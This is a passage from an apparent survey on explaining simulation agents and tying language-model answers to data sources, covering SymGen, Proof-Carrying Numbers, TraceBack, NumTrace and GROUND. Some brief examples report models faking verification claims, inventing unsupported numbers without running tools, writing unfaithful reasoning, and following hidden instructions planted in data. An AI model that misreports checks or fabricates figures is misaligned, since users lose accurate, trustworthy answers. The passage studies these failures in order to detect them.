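If an agent's choices depend on explicit goals and constraints, a planning program can identify which goals conflict. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use language models only to translate between the user and such a program.

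In their small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match both take place in the evening, so the parent can't do both. The planner looks for two kinds of set:

- **A minimal conflict** is a set of goals that can't all be met, although any smaller selection from the set can be. Here it is {dinner, match}.
- **A minimal correction** is a set of goals that makes the rest possible when the parent drops it, with no goal dropped unnecessarily. Here there are two, {dinner} and {match}.

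Suppose a parent's current plan includes a sports match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" One language model classifies this as a question about how to achieve a goal and identifies the goal as cooking dinner. The program computes that the parent would have to give up the match, and another language model turns this result into "You'd need to cancel the sports match." Before answering, the interface shows how the question was interpreted, so the parent can spot a mistranslation.

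Fouilhé and colleagues tested this with 131 people, who had up to 15 minutes to plan a more complicated afternoon with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible plan scored 27. Sixty-six participants used the language-model interface, and the other 65 chose from fixed questions and received answers from templates.

Participants rated the language-model interface significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier, but their plans were not significantly better, with average scores of 20.8 and 20.5. In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. More engaged participants might have done better anyway, so this doesn't show that asking questions raised their scores.

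The experiment provides only partial evidence about accuracy. Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 questions and found that the language model had classified both the question and its goals correctly in 91. They did not measure how often the final explanations matched the planner's results, and an explanation can be wrong or incomplete even when the computation is correct.

For a simulated person, the method's explanation would also need to match how the program chose the action. The conflict explains why a parent can't both cook and attend the match, but not why the parent chose the match, which depends on the parent's preferences. If the simulation picked activities at random, the conflict would still exist but would not explain the choice at all.

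### Narratives built from execution traces

Users may also want an account of a whole sequence of actions. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) studies how to produce one from an execution trace, a log of what an AI agent did and what information it received. The agents used tools such as web search to answer questions and were not simulated people, but their traces resemble a simulation's event log.

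The method first builds a structured report. It splits the agent's task into requirements, the smallest parts that someone can check separately. For example, finding the largest school in a town and naming its head teacher would be two requirements. At each step, a language model identifies which requirements the agent treated as settled and what evidence the trace contains for them, with a pointer to each item. A program discards pointers that don't lead to suitable evidence and labels mismatches, such as a head teacher's name that the agent treated as settled without any evidence. Finally, a language model turns the report into a narrative, with instructions to use nothing else.

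To test the reports, human annotators wrote their own versions for 32 traces. The score measures how much of the human version a generated report reproduces:

score = requirements represented correctly / requirements in the human version

The full method averaged 0.816, while reports that a language model wrote in a single attempt averaged 0.061. Both figures cover all the steps in a trace. The scoring was strict because any discrepancy in a requirement's status or evidence counted as an error. Vineis and colleagues also designed the format both methods had to follow, which may have favoured their own.

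The narratives give a better idea of what a user would notice. Human evaluators rated narratives from the full method, ones based on the single-attempt reports, and ones a language model wrote directly from the trace. The table shows the share of favourable ratings, based on 23 to 32 narratives in each row. For faithfulness, favourable ratings include partial agreement.

| Source of the narrative | Faithful to the trace | Complete | Good overall |
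|---|---|---|---|
| Report from the full method | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Single-attempt report | 87% | 48% | 55% |
| Trace alone | 48% | 70% | 22% |

The single-attempt reports scored close to zero, yet most of the narratives based on them were faithful. The main problem with these narratives was that they left things out. Narratives written directly from the trace often seemed complete, but fewer than half were faithful. A test that measures only completeness or only faithfulness would be a poor guide to which method to use.

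An automatic grader missed much of the difference. It rated 83% of the narratives written directly from the trace as good overall, while human evaluators rated only 22% as good. Vineis and colleagues suggest that the grader may give more weight to fluent writing and apparent completeness. A developer relying on it could have concluded that the simplest method was good enough.

All the reports and narratives came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and stronger models may write better narratives directly from a trace. The method also can't recover what the trace leaves out. For example, the method could accurately describe each of a simulated pupil's absences but give no cause for them if the program never logged one.

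### Interviewing agents that a language model drives

When a language model drives the agents, there are no written rules to log, so researchers often ask the agents for their reasons. CAMEL-AI's *Interview* documents a function for this in OASIS, a social media simulator. A researcher sends an agent a question, and OASIS stores the question, the reply, the agent's identifier and the time in a database table.

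The documentation's example unintentionally shows why an agent's reply may not explain its behaviour. The researcher uses a script to make agent 0 post "Earth is flat." Two steps later, the researcher uses the same script to ask the agent what it thinks about the shape of the Earth and why. The agent might argue for a flat Earth or reject the idea. Neither reply could explain the post, because its exact words came from the script.

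Most posts in such a simulation come from the language model, but the model still writes its interview replies afterwards. The log can confirm agent 0's claim that it posted about the Earth, but if the agent adds that it did so because it distrusts scientists, the log can at most show whether it had expressed that view before.

The stored interview can mislead later users too. A summary might state that agent 0 posted because it distrusts scientists and cite a real database entry, but the entry shows only that the agent gave this reason when a researcher asked. An interface should word the summary that way. Developers should also mark scripted actions in the log so that nobody mistakes them for the agent's own choices.

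Some simulations also save the reasoning that the language model writes before it acts. That reasoning could have influenced the action, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) argues that any such trace is only a hypothesis about the process behind the action. It cites research in which models wrote fluent reasoning that left out what had affected their answers.

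An agent's action alone doesn't show why it acted, because different reasons can lead to the same behaviour. Kim and Boggust give the example of two teenagers who don't post on social media. One writes a draft and deletes it for fear of who might see it, while the other never thinks of posting. A simulation could reproduce the number of posts without reproducing the reasons, which would matter to anyone using it to decide how to change the platform.

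Kim and Boggust distinguish two ways of judging an agent's stated reasons. Faithfulness is whether the reasons reflect how the model produced the action, and "representational adequacy" is whether they match the reasons of the people the agent represents. A simulated teenager could give a reason that real teenagers recognise, even though it played no part in the model's output. Interviews with real teenagers could support the adequacy of that reason but couldn't establish its faithfulness.

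Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, argue that believable conversation is not evidence that a model makes decisions as people do. For research into causes, they recommend limiting the language model to defined parts of a simulation with explicit rules. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) adds that a simulation may appear to explain a social pattern but produce it by some other means. For example, a language model might reproduce a familiar dropout rate because it learned the figure in training, even if its simulated pupils give other reasons for leaving school.

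Kim and Boggust suggest testing a stated reason by editing it and checking whether the action changes appropriately, though they report no results from this kind of test. Suppose a simulated teenager deletes a draft because two friends might share it. A researcher could edit the reasoning to say that the friends are trustworthy and have the model choose again. Because the output can vary by chance, the researcher would need to run both versions repeatedly. If the teenager deleted the draft in 90 of 100 runs with the original reasoning and 88 of 100 with the edited version, the worry about friends probably had little effect. If the edited version instead produced 30 deletions, the stated reason would have much better support.

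## Linking each statement in an answer to its source

Provenance is the trail from a statement back to the records, query and simulation run that produced it. A reply can be correct but lack provenance. Suppose the invented Hill Road school replies, "Grades 2 to 5 have 158 pupils, and the largest is Grade 3, with 44." To check this, a user has to find the record and work out which entries matter. An interface can save the user this work by attaching a source to each number while the model writes, just before the answer appears on screen, or after the answer is finished.

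### Writing field names instead of numbers

A language model can't miscopy a number that it never writes. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, gave models data with named fields and had them write a field's name wherever a value belonged. With this method, SymGen, a model might describe Hill Road as follows:

```
Grade 3 has {{ pupils.grade_3 }} pupils. Grades 2 to 5 have
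{{ pupils.grade_2 + pupils.grade_3 + pupils.grade_4 + pupils.grade_5 }}.
```

A program replaces the first expression with 44 and the second with 158. It also keeps the links, so a user who points at the 158 can see the four entries behind it.

SymGen has a direct variant, in which the model writes the field names from the start, and an indirect one, in which it first writes an ordinary answer and then, given a second prompt, replaces the values with field names. The indirect variant should preserve the quality of the prose, but it uses about twice as many tokens. GPT-3.5 couldn't follow it reliably, so the researchers used it only with GPT-4.

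Three of the researchers checked direct-variant summaries of 20 basketball games to see whether the references pointed to the right fields. The references were correct 99.77% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. For comparison, a simple program searched the text for each value in the data and linked every match to that value's field. Its links were correct only 35.40% and 46.10% of the time, respectively, because the same small numbers appear many times in a game's statistics. An interface that adds links afterwards by matching numbers would have the same problem.

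Some references can't be filled in. If the model writes "pupils.grade_7" and the data has no such field, the program prints "undefined". If the syntax is broken, the whole reply fails. In tests on biographies and basketball summaries, at most 4% of outputs had an unfilled reference and at most 2% failed completely. These errors are easy to see, but a drop in answer quality is harder to notice. On 32 questions about companies, having to write references reduced GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers from 93.75% to 65.63% and GPT-4's from 93.75% to 87.50%.

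Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. With any model, SymGen controls the numbers but not the words around them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warn that this can produce "verifiable but incorrect" text.

### Fixing the claim before the model writes

A successor to this approach leaves fewer decisions to the model. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of turning finished statistics into reports, using Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one, which resembled SymGen, the model chose which findings and numbers to include, and a template printed them. In another, called claim-locked reporting, a program first listed the permitted claims, each with a source, its numbers, a direction (such as an increase) and a limit on how strongly the report could word it. The program then printed the numbers, and the model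 wrote only the connecting sentences.

They first had the models write up the same brain-scan results several times and measured how much of the numerical content stayed the same. It was 61.1% with the template and 98.5% with locked claims. A report can repeat the same mistake every time, so they also had people check summaries of clinical trials for reversed directions, such as a decrease where the trial had found an increase. Among summaries that stated a clear direction, 17 of 119 from the template reversed it, compared with 14 of 117 that the models wrote freely and none of 116 with locked claims. Having a program print the numbers therefore did not reduce these reversals. Locked claims had none partly because the program received the correct direction in advance.

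Suppose enrolment in Hill Road's Grade 3 rose from 41 pupils to 44 during the simulated year. A model that only fills in field names could still write that the grade "shrank to 44". A locked claim would prevent this by including both numbers and the word "rose". But a developer has to specify in advance which claims the program can build, which is practical for enrolment figures but much less practical for whatever else users might ask.

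### A mark that only the display program can award

Proof-Carrying Numbers lets the model write numbers itself but checks them before they reach the screen. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that the program fetching the data should return every value as a structured claim:

c = ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v*, u, m⟩

For Grade 3 at Hill Road, the seven parts could be as follows.

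| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim identifier | C-058 |
| Indicator | Pupils enrolled in Grade 3 |
| Entity | Hill Road, SCH-017 |
| Time | Day 120 |
| Reference value, v* | 44 |
| Unit, u | Pupils |
| Metadata, m | Simulation run 12 |

When the model uses this value, it puts the number inside a tag that names claim C-058. The result is a claim-bound token, which contains the claim's identifier, the number to display and, optionally, the matching rule to apply. The display program looks up the claim, converts the number to the claim's unit and compares it with the claim's value. The developer decides which of four matching rules to allow.

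| Rule | Stored value | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 44 | "44" | "45" |
| Rounded, to one decimal place | 39.667 | "39.7" | "39.6" |
| Alias, for permitted units such as thousands | 12,000 | "12 thousand" | "13 thousand" |
| Tolerance, here 1% | 238 | "about 240" | "240" |

The tolerance rule accepts a displayed number v if |v − v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|), where δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a proportional one. It also requires a word such as "about", so "240" without such a word fails.

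The user then sees each number in one of three states. A verified number passed the check and carries a mark with its source. A flagged number has a tag but failed the check, so it appears with a warning. A bare number has no tag and appears without a mark.

In Solatorio's example, the stored growth rate of the Philippine economy was 5.69201612823412%. The model's answer rounded this reasonably to 5.69%, but the rule requiring an exact match flagged it. Comparing whole numbers instead would avoid such warnings, but it would also accept "6%" when the stored value is 5.7%.

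The display program adds the mark because a language model can write a tick or the word "verified" as easily as any other text. In Sun and colleagues' bowling example, DeepSeek-V3 falsely announced that it had verified the user's identity. Under Solatorio's protocol, the display program would ignore that claim, as well as any tick that a hidden instruction in the data had prompted the model to write.

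Solatorio proves several properties of the protocol, the most important being soundness. Soundness means that if the program marks a number as verified, at least one retrieved claim matches that number under the chosen rules. The proof is short because the program marks a number only after finding such a match. The rules compare only values and units, so the theorem doesn't establish that the sentence describes the claim correctly or that the simulation's data are right.

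Solatorio provides sample code but no measured results. The paper mentions that models tagged numbers with "reasonable recall" in early experiments, but it gives no figures and calls for further empirical work. Recall is important because the protocol can check only the numbers that the model tags.

*Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes an interface to a power-grid simulation, reports that DeepSeek-R1, when asked about the capacity at one point in the grid, answered "approximately 127 MW" without running the simulation. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. Solatorio's protocol would have left the 127 unmarked, but a user who didn't notice the missing mark could still have believed it. *Grid-Mind* adds a program that checks the finished reply for numbers not supported by a simulation result. With this and two other safeguards, the researchers detected no such numbers on their test prompts, though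 they don't claim a formal guarantee.

### Citing table cells after the answer is written

An interface can also search for the supporting entries after the model has answered in ordinary prose. *TRACEBACK* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers about a single table. Suppose a user asks for Hill Road's largest grade with fewer than 40 pupils, and the model answers, "Grade 6, with 39." TraceBack would process the answer in five steps, using a language model for each.

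1. It selects the columns that matter, here the grade and the number of pupils.
2. It writes a filter that keeps the relevant rows, here Grades 2, 4 and 6.
3. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as which grades have fewer than 40 pupils and which of those has the most.
4. It finds the cells that answer each smaller question.
5. It matches the cells to phrases in the answer.

The result should include the values for Grade 2 (38) and Grade 4 (36). The answer doesn't state them, but readers need them to confirm that Grade 6 is the largest of the three.

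CITEBench, built to test TraceBack, is a set of about 1,500 questions and answers for which people marked the necessary cells. Precision is the share of cited cells that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary cells that the system cited. If a system cited all six of Hill Road's grades for the total of 158, its recall would be 100% but its precision only 67%, because two of the six cells are irrelevant. The table compares TraceBack, running on GPT-4o, with the best result from four other methods on each measure.

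| Source of the tables | Precision: TraceBack | Precision: best other | Recall: TraceBack | Recall: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, short descriptions | 74.20% | 42.70% | 67.05% | 53.80% |
| Wikipedia, longer answers | 89.81% | 56.50% | 78.84% | 46.16% |
| Airline financial reports | 52.37% | 31.96% | 95.22% | 97.10% |

TraceBack is clearly better overall, but on the airline tables almost half of its citations were unnecessary, and on the first set it missed a third of the cells it needed to cite. The airline result depends heavily on the set-up, since removing the steps that narrow down the table raised precision to 86.33%.

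Simply asking a model for the cells can give much worse results. In *VITAB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a data table, a question and the correct answer, and asked which cells supported it. The table shows the average results for four models of about 4 billion parameters, along with their accuracy at answering such questions themselves.

| Form of the table | Questions answered correctly | Supporting cells identified correctly |
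|---|---|---|
| Image | 48.66% | 33.89% |
| Markdown text | 55.08% | 25.55% |
| JSON, a format of nested named fields | 55.16% | 0.88% |

SymGen also used JSON, yet its references were almost always right. This may be because its models copied field names from the data, while these models had to give coordinates such as B3. The models and tables also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. Still, it makes sense to give every value in an agent record a readable name.

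When a system adds citations after the model has answered, even an accurate citation may identify cells that support the answer but that the model never used. If a model without access to the record correctly guesses that Grade 3 has 44 pupils, TraceBack can cite the correct entry and make the guess look grounded. CITEBench pairs its questions with reference answers, so it doesn't measure what TraceBack cites for a wrong answer.

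### The right number with the wrong meaning

None of these techniques reliably prevents the user from seeing a real source next to a false statement. For example, a model might reply "158 pupils dropped out" when 158 is the number of pupils enrolled in Grades 2 to 5. SymGen would insert the number correctly into the false sentence. Solatorio's display program would mark the number as verified if the model tagged it with the enrolment claim. TraceBack could link it to the four enrolment entries.

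Current models make this kind of mistake far more often than they miscopy numbers. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models 540 questions about company filings and checked the numbers in their reports. The value check tested whether each number matched its source, and the binding check tested whether it referred to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the report claimed. For Hill Road's 158, those would be the school, enrolment, day 120, pupils, and Grades 2 to 5.

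| Result | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the value check | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed the binding check | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Right number, wrong meaning | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

In one case, GPT-6 Astra reported that a group of investment firms held 256 shares in a company. That was the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645. On questions about such groups, roughly 91% of the numbers passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check. A simulation interface could make the same mistake by giving Hill Road's 238 pupils as the total for all 60 schools in its town.

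The group results cover only nine groups, and the models sometimes lacked the documents they needed. The last row also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, a slightly different error from mislabelling a number. After a financial analyst reviewed a sample, the estimated pass rate for binding fell from 90.6% to 88.0%, so the automatic check had probably overestimated it slightly.

Numbers from computer experiments are misattributed in a similar way. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, and labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed values.

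Alfaqeeh and colleagues then built a stricter program that compares the words around a number with the labels attached to matching values in the files. It repeats the comparison with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers put in the same sentence, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 in place of 0.8749. The program certifies the number only if its labels fit the sentence well enough and fit better than those of any decoy. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications, or 92%.

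The program certified only about a quarter of the claims, but most of the rest turned out to be traceable too, so a missing certificate is poor evidence that a number is wrong. The program also skips whole numbers, because most whole numbers in research papers are counts, index numbers or years. It could check Hill Road's average of 39.7 pupils per grade but would ignore 44 and 158.

A reference can also be wrong even when the sentence is right. Suppose Hill Road's record lists a school bus with 44 seats, and the model links its statement that Grade 3 has 44 pupils to the seat count. The statement is correct today, so a check of the value would pass. If enrolment rises to 52, the same reference will still produce 44. Changing one field and asking again, which is the test for grounding, would expose the error.

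A simple improvement is to show both a mark and the source's description next to the number. A user who reads "158 pupils dropped out" beside "pupils enrolled, Grades 2 to 5, day 120" has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. In Solatorio's protocol, the claim already contains most of that description. The program could also print the description as part of the sentence, so that the model cannot rename the number.

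### Totals need their queries

The 158 isn't stored in Hill Road's record, so no single cell can be its source. Citing four cells works for one school, but a list of cells would be useless for a count across Epicast's 324 million agents. The practical source there is the query, together with the run and the simulated time it covered. Anyone can then rerun the query and inspect its conditions. Solatorio and Anvekar et al. both leave aggregates to future work, but a developer can already store a query's result as a claim, with the query in the claim's metadata.

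*Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes an AI system for financial trading, sets stricter rules for calculated numbers. The stated formula has to give the reported result, and every input needs its own evidence from the run that the answer refers to. If run 12 has 158 pupils in Grades 2 to 5 and run 13 has 161, a reply about run 13 can't use the 158, even though the number exists in the data. Files that the model wrote or edited don't count as output from the calculation software, since the model could otherwise supply its own evidence. *Vibe-Trading* acknowledges that these checks don't guarantee the right unit label or interpretation.

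A sentence can misstate a number even when the query it cites is correct. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes reports from large databases, and includes a check of 50 numerical claims that cited an SQL query. The query was right for 94% of the claims and uncertain for the other 6%. Only 86% of the numbers matched the query's result, while 10% did not and 4% were uncertain. The sample is small, but it suggests that the errors arose mainly when the system wrote the result into the text. Having a program insert the result, as SymGen does, would mean the model doesn't have to write the number itself.

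### Words that have no cell

Words such as "most", "largest", "rose" and "only" can matter as much to an answer's meaning as its numbers, and a program can check the comparisons they stand for. For example, the only numbers in "Most of Hill Road's pupils are in Grades 1 to 3" are the names of the grades, but a program can check the statement if the developer defines "most" as more than half. The three grades have 123 of the 238 pupils, or 51.7%, so the statement is true.

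A sentence that gives a reason may be only partly traceable to the record. In "Grade 4 is small because young families have left", the size of the grade has a source, but the reason doesn't. The interface should mark only the first part as checked, since a single mark for the whole sentence would imply that the reason had been checked too.

Automatic measures of accuracy can miss such words too. Fan and colleagues describe a report that stated the opposite of a drug study's result but still received a perfect 1.00 from FActScore, a widely used measure of factual support, because the report reused numbers from the source.

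### Checking finished text against the database

A separate checker can check each sentence by querying the database, without relying on the model's references. Given "158 pupils dropped out", it would count the dropouts. If it finds 3, it can reject the sentence even though 158 appears elsewhere in the database.

*MM-ReportBench* (2026) uses this approach to grade reports based on tables. One model turns each numerical claim into a question, and three others independently write and run SQL queries to answer it. The claim passes if at least two of the three agree within 1%. That margin is too loose for small counts, since a reply of 157 pupils would pass when the true number is 158. Agreement also does little to catch a misreading that the models share, such as leaving Grades 2 and 5 out of "between Grade 2 and Grade 5".

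*Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) presents a claim checker that returns each verdict with the SQL behind it, so a reader who knows SQL can inspect or change the query. The checker judged 94.3% of claims correctly on TabFact, a standard test that uses small tables.

Checking claims against large databases is much harder. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims about databases averaging 4.6 million records. The models could query the data and had to decide whether it supported a claim, contradicted it or was insufficient. More than half scored below 55%. Most current leading models are newer than those tested and may do better. The claims come from BIRD, where Jin and colleagues found many wrong answers, so the test may have marked some of the models' correct answers wrong.

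A checker can also flag sentences that are correct. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn source material into an SQL database and use it to check finished texts for hallucinations. On texts written from structured data, it flagged 90.0% of those containing a hallucination, and 86.8% of its warnings were correct. Without a database, the same model flagged 95.5%, but only 76.6% of its warnings were correct. A simulation interface already has a database, so it could skip the construction step and avoid the errors that step introduces.

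The models in Theologitis and colleagues' test also struggled to recognise when the data couldn't settle a claim. One example was the claim that most families in a Californian town choose homeschooling, although the database contains nothing about homeschooling. Similarly, the record has no information about the explanation that young families have left Hill Road's area. A checker should report this, but a language model used as the checker may accept the explanation because it sounds plausible.

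## Testing the interface and checking answers by hand

A program can compute the correct answers to many test questions from a simulation's records, as Roig did for the RIKER benchmark, whereas people have to write the answers for most question-answering systems. For example, one query for the number of pupils in a grade, applied to six grades in each of a town's 60 schools, produces 360 questions with known answers.

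### What to ask

A test made up only of such lookups would miss most of the failures users are likely to encounter. A better test covers at least these kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example for Hill Road | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | How many pupils are in Grade 3? | 44 |
| Aggregate | How many pupils are in Grades 2 to 5? | 158 |
| Unanswerable | Who is the head teacher? | The record has no such name |
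| Ambiguous | How big is the school? | A question back, or "238 pupils" with that reading stated |
| Reason | Why did this pupil drop out? | The rule and the absences that triggered it |
| Altered record | How old are Grade 1 pupils, in a copy of the record that makes them 15? | 15 |

The set needs several kinds of unanswerable questions, because an interface that declines to name the head teacher may still describe a school that doesn't exist, or events on a date after the run ended. It also needs questions whose correct answer is zero, so that an interface can't score well by treating every empty result as missing data.

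Altered records test whether the model follows the data when they contradict what it learned in training. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues took records of 167 famous scientists and made copies in which half or all of the selected facts, such as birthplace or spouse, came from other scientists. GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries from the data, then answered questions using only the obituary. With no examples in the prompt, 69% of these answers matched the data exactly when the obituary was ordinary text, and 72% when it used field names. These scores don't show how often the model gave the real fact instead of the altered one, because they combine altered and unaltered records and some obituaries left facts out. Asking the same question about both versions of a record would show this.

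Reasons are the hardest to score, because a program can't compare a paragraph with a number. The simulatability test in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* scores predictions instead. A language model uses each explanation to write five predictions of what the agent would do if its situation changed in a specified way. A program then makes each change, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions. In a survival game with three trained agents, the simplest language-model explainer scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency but 0.14 for faithfulness. A method that tested its own claims on the agent before replying scored 0.46 for faithfulness.

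The agents in such a test should behave unusually, because a language model can predict outcomes on familiar data from general knowledge, which lets a poor explanation score well. One agent in the game, for example, avoided attacking monsters. A simulated pupil who attends school more often when it rains would serve the same purpose.

### Separate measures

A single accuracy score mixes failures that matter to different degrees. These six measures keep them apart.

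| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | Correct answers / answerable questions |
| Invented-identifier rate | Questions where the model used a nonexistent identifier / questions that need an identifier |
| Correct refusal | Unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions |
| Needless refusal | Answerable questions declined / all answerable questions |
| Source precision | Necessary entries cited / all entries cited |
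| Source recall | Necessary entries cited / all necessary entries |

Invented identifiers need their own measure because they can produce correct answers by luck. A query about a nonexistent school returns zero dropouts, which matches the expected answer if the real school had none. The model that invented identifiers for 43% of Chethan's questions could have answered some of those questions correctly this way.

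To see what an overall score can hide, suppose a developer gives two interfaces 180 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones.

| Outcome | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 171 | 150 |
| Answerable, wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Answerable, declined | 4 | 25 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 4 | 18 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 16 | 2 |

Interface A handles 175 of the 200 questions properly, or 87.5%, and B handles 168, or 84%. But A answers 80% of the unanswerable questions, and its users receive 21 false answers, compared with 7 for B's users. B refuses more readily, so its needless refusal rate is higher, at 13.9% compared with 2.2% for A.

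The ranking also depends on how many unanswerable questions the developer happened to include. If they make up a share u of the test, the overall scores are:

A: 0.95(1 − u) + 0.20u

B: 0.833(1 − u) + 0.90u

A and B are equal at u = 1/7, or about 14%. In this test u was 10%, so A did better. B would have done better if 40 of 200 questions had been unanswerable (u = 20%).

Twenty unanswerable questions are too few, because a system that wrongly answers one in ten would still decline all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With 50 questions, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

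### The GROUND benchmark

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) uses separate measures to test a system of the same name, which answers questions about company data. The main test uses an invented network of car dealers and has 100 questions. Of these, 82 require an SQL query, and for the other 18 the system should decline to answer or ask what the user means.

The test compared four systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8. Along with the question, one received the table definitions, another received descriptions of tables that matched the question's keywords, and a third received approved business definitions. The fourth, GROUND, received the business definitions and the rules on which data each user may see. A program also checked GROUND's queries and sent faulty ones back, up to three times.

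| System | Queries that ran | Correct results | Questions with a detected error | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table definitions | 95.1% | 0% | 79% | 88.9% |
| Matching descriptions | 64.6% | 0% | 54% | 72.2% |
| Business definitions | 98.8% | 50.0% | 40% | 88.9% |
| GROUND | 100% | 95.1% | 0% | 94.4% |

The six kinds of errors are references to nonexistent tables or columns, wrong formulas, invalid links between tables, counting the wrong unit (such as counting each line of a repair order as an order), missing filters, and showing users data they aren't allowed to see.

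Nearly every query in the first row ran, but none was correct. "Service revenue", for instance, covers only closed retail orders at active dealers, but that system's prompt didn't include this definition. The zero therefore reflects missing information more than a lack of ability. The three simpler systems also never received the access rules, so they had little chance of following them.

The refusal scores barely separate GROUND from two of the simpler systems. GROUND handled 17 of the 18 questions as expected, and those two handled 16. In its one miss, GROUND refused a request when the answer key called for asking the user a question. Pillai reports that the system with matching descriptions often rejected answerable questions, but gives no rate for these needless refusals, so the effects of excessive caution and broken queries can't be separated in that system's 64.6%.

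GROUND scored 79.3% when a result had to match the answer key exactly, including its columns, and 95.1% when only the values had to match. The four remaining misses don't clearly count against it either. One result had the right numbers in a different layout, and the other three answered questions that didn't state the year used in the answer key.

The 0% error rate needs more caution, because GROUND checks its queries with the same program that scores them. An error that the program can't detect would pass both the check and the scoring. Pillai repeated the test with 40 questions about real American vehicle-safety data and answers written by hand. GROUND got every result right at first and 97.1% in later runs, while the other systems got 62% to 68%. This supports the accuracy figure, but the repeat test still used GROUND's own program to check for errors.

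A harder set of 40 questions included 16 about measures that sounded plausible but had no approved definition. Across four models and three runs each, GROUND never omitted a required filter or broke an access rule, because a program enforces both. Declining to answer still depended on the model, and correct refusals averaged between 71% and 86%. When a question asked for a "year-over-year change", Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own growth formula in all three runs. Many users would accept that formula, but the test counted it as an invention. Anyone testing a simulation interface has to decide beforehand which calculations the model may define.

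### When the scorer is wrong

A common way to score a query is to run it and compare its result with a reference query's result. In *The Stochastic Shift*, Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on queries that contain an instruction for a language model, for example to pick out positive film reviews. In one case, the reference query found 9 positive reviews and an equally valid query found 11 because its instruction was worded slightly differently, so the method marked the second query wrong.

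They also tried language models as judges. One judge made up a small database on which the two queries might give different results. Another explained each query and compared the explanations. Their own method scored the ordinary SQL and the language-model instruction separately. The table shows the results on two database systems.

| Scoring method | BigQuery: valid accepted | BigQuery: flawed rejected | ThalamusDB: valid accepted | ThalamusDB: flawed rejected |
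|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare results | 36.0% | 90.9% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Imagine a database | 68.0% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Compare explanations | 76.0% | 90.9% | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| Score parts separately | 100% | 90.9% | 91.7% | 100% |

The ThalamusDB percentages are very rough because they seem to be based on only three flawed queries. The poor scores for comparing results also apply mainly to free text, such as posts by simulated social media users. Two valid queries for Hill Road's total enrolment should both return exactly 238.

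A flawed query of any kind can also return the right result by coincidence. One query lacked the instruction to remove duplicates, but the database happened to contain none, so the result matched the reference query's and was scored as correct. The judge that used an imagined database caught this mistake, but it also rejected about a third of the valid queries. With a simulation, the developer can catch such mistakes more easily by running it with several random seeds and comparing the two queries on every resulting database, since a coincidence in one run may not recur in the next.

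The reference answers can be wrong too. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, checked the reference queries for 12 tasks from BIRD and found that one belonged to a different question and another conflicted with the hint that participants received. The majority verdict of three language-model judges matched the result comparison on 87.5% of 240 submitted queries. A third of the disagreements came from the mismatched reference query, so reviewing cases where scorers disagree is a good first step in finding errors in an answer key.

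### How well people find errors

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested whether links to the data help people check a text. Sixty participants each checked four summaries of basketball games against the statistics. Two summaries had links that showed a number's source when the participant pointed at the number, and two had none. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing one false number, which differed from the true one by at most 2.

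Participants took an average of 1.98 minutes per summary with links and 2.50 minutes without them, a reduction of about 20%. Links did not make them better at finding errors, but they were slightly more confident with links (4.63 versus 4.44 on a five-point scale).

The researchers had created each error by pointing a reference at the wrong field. The equivalent at Hill Road would be "Grade 4 has 38 pupils", with a link to the entry for Grade 2. Anyone who reads the link's label can see the mistake, but participants with links caught no more errors than those without. An always-visible label might work better than one that appears only when the reader points at the link, but the study didn't test this.

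The kind of help people get when checking answers matters more than whether they get any. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation attributed in the instructions to "a different AI".

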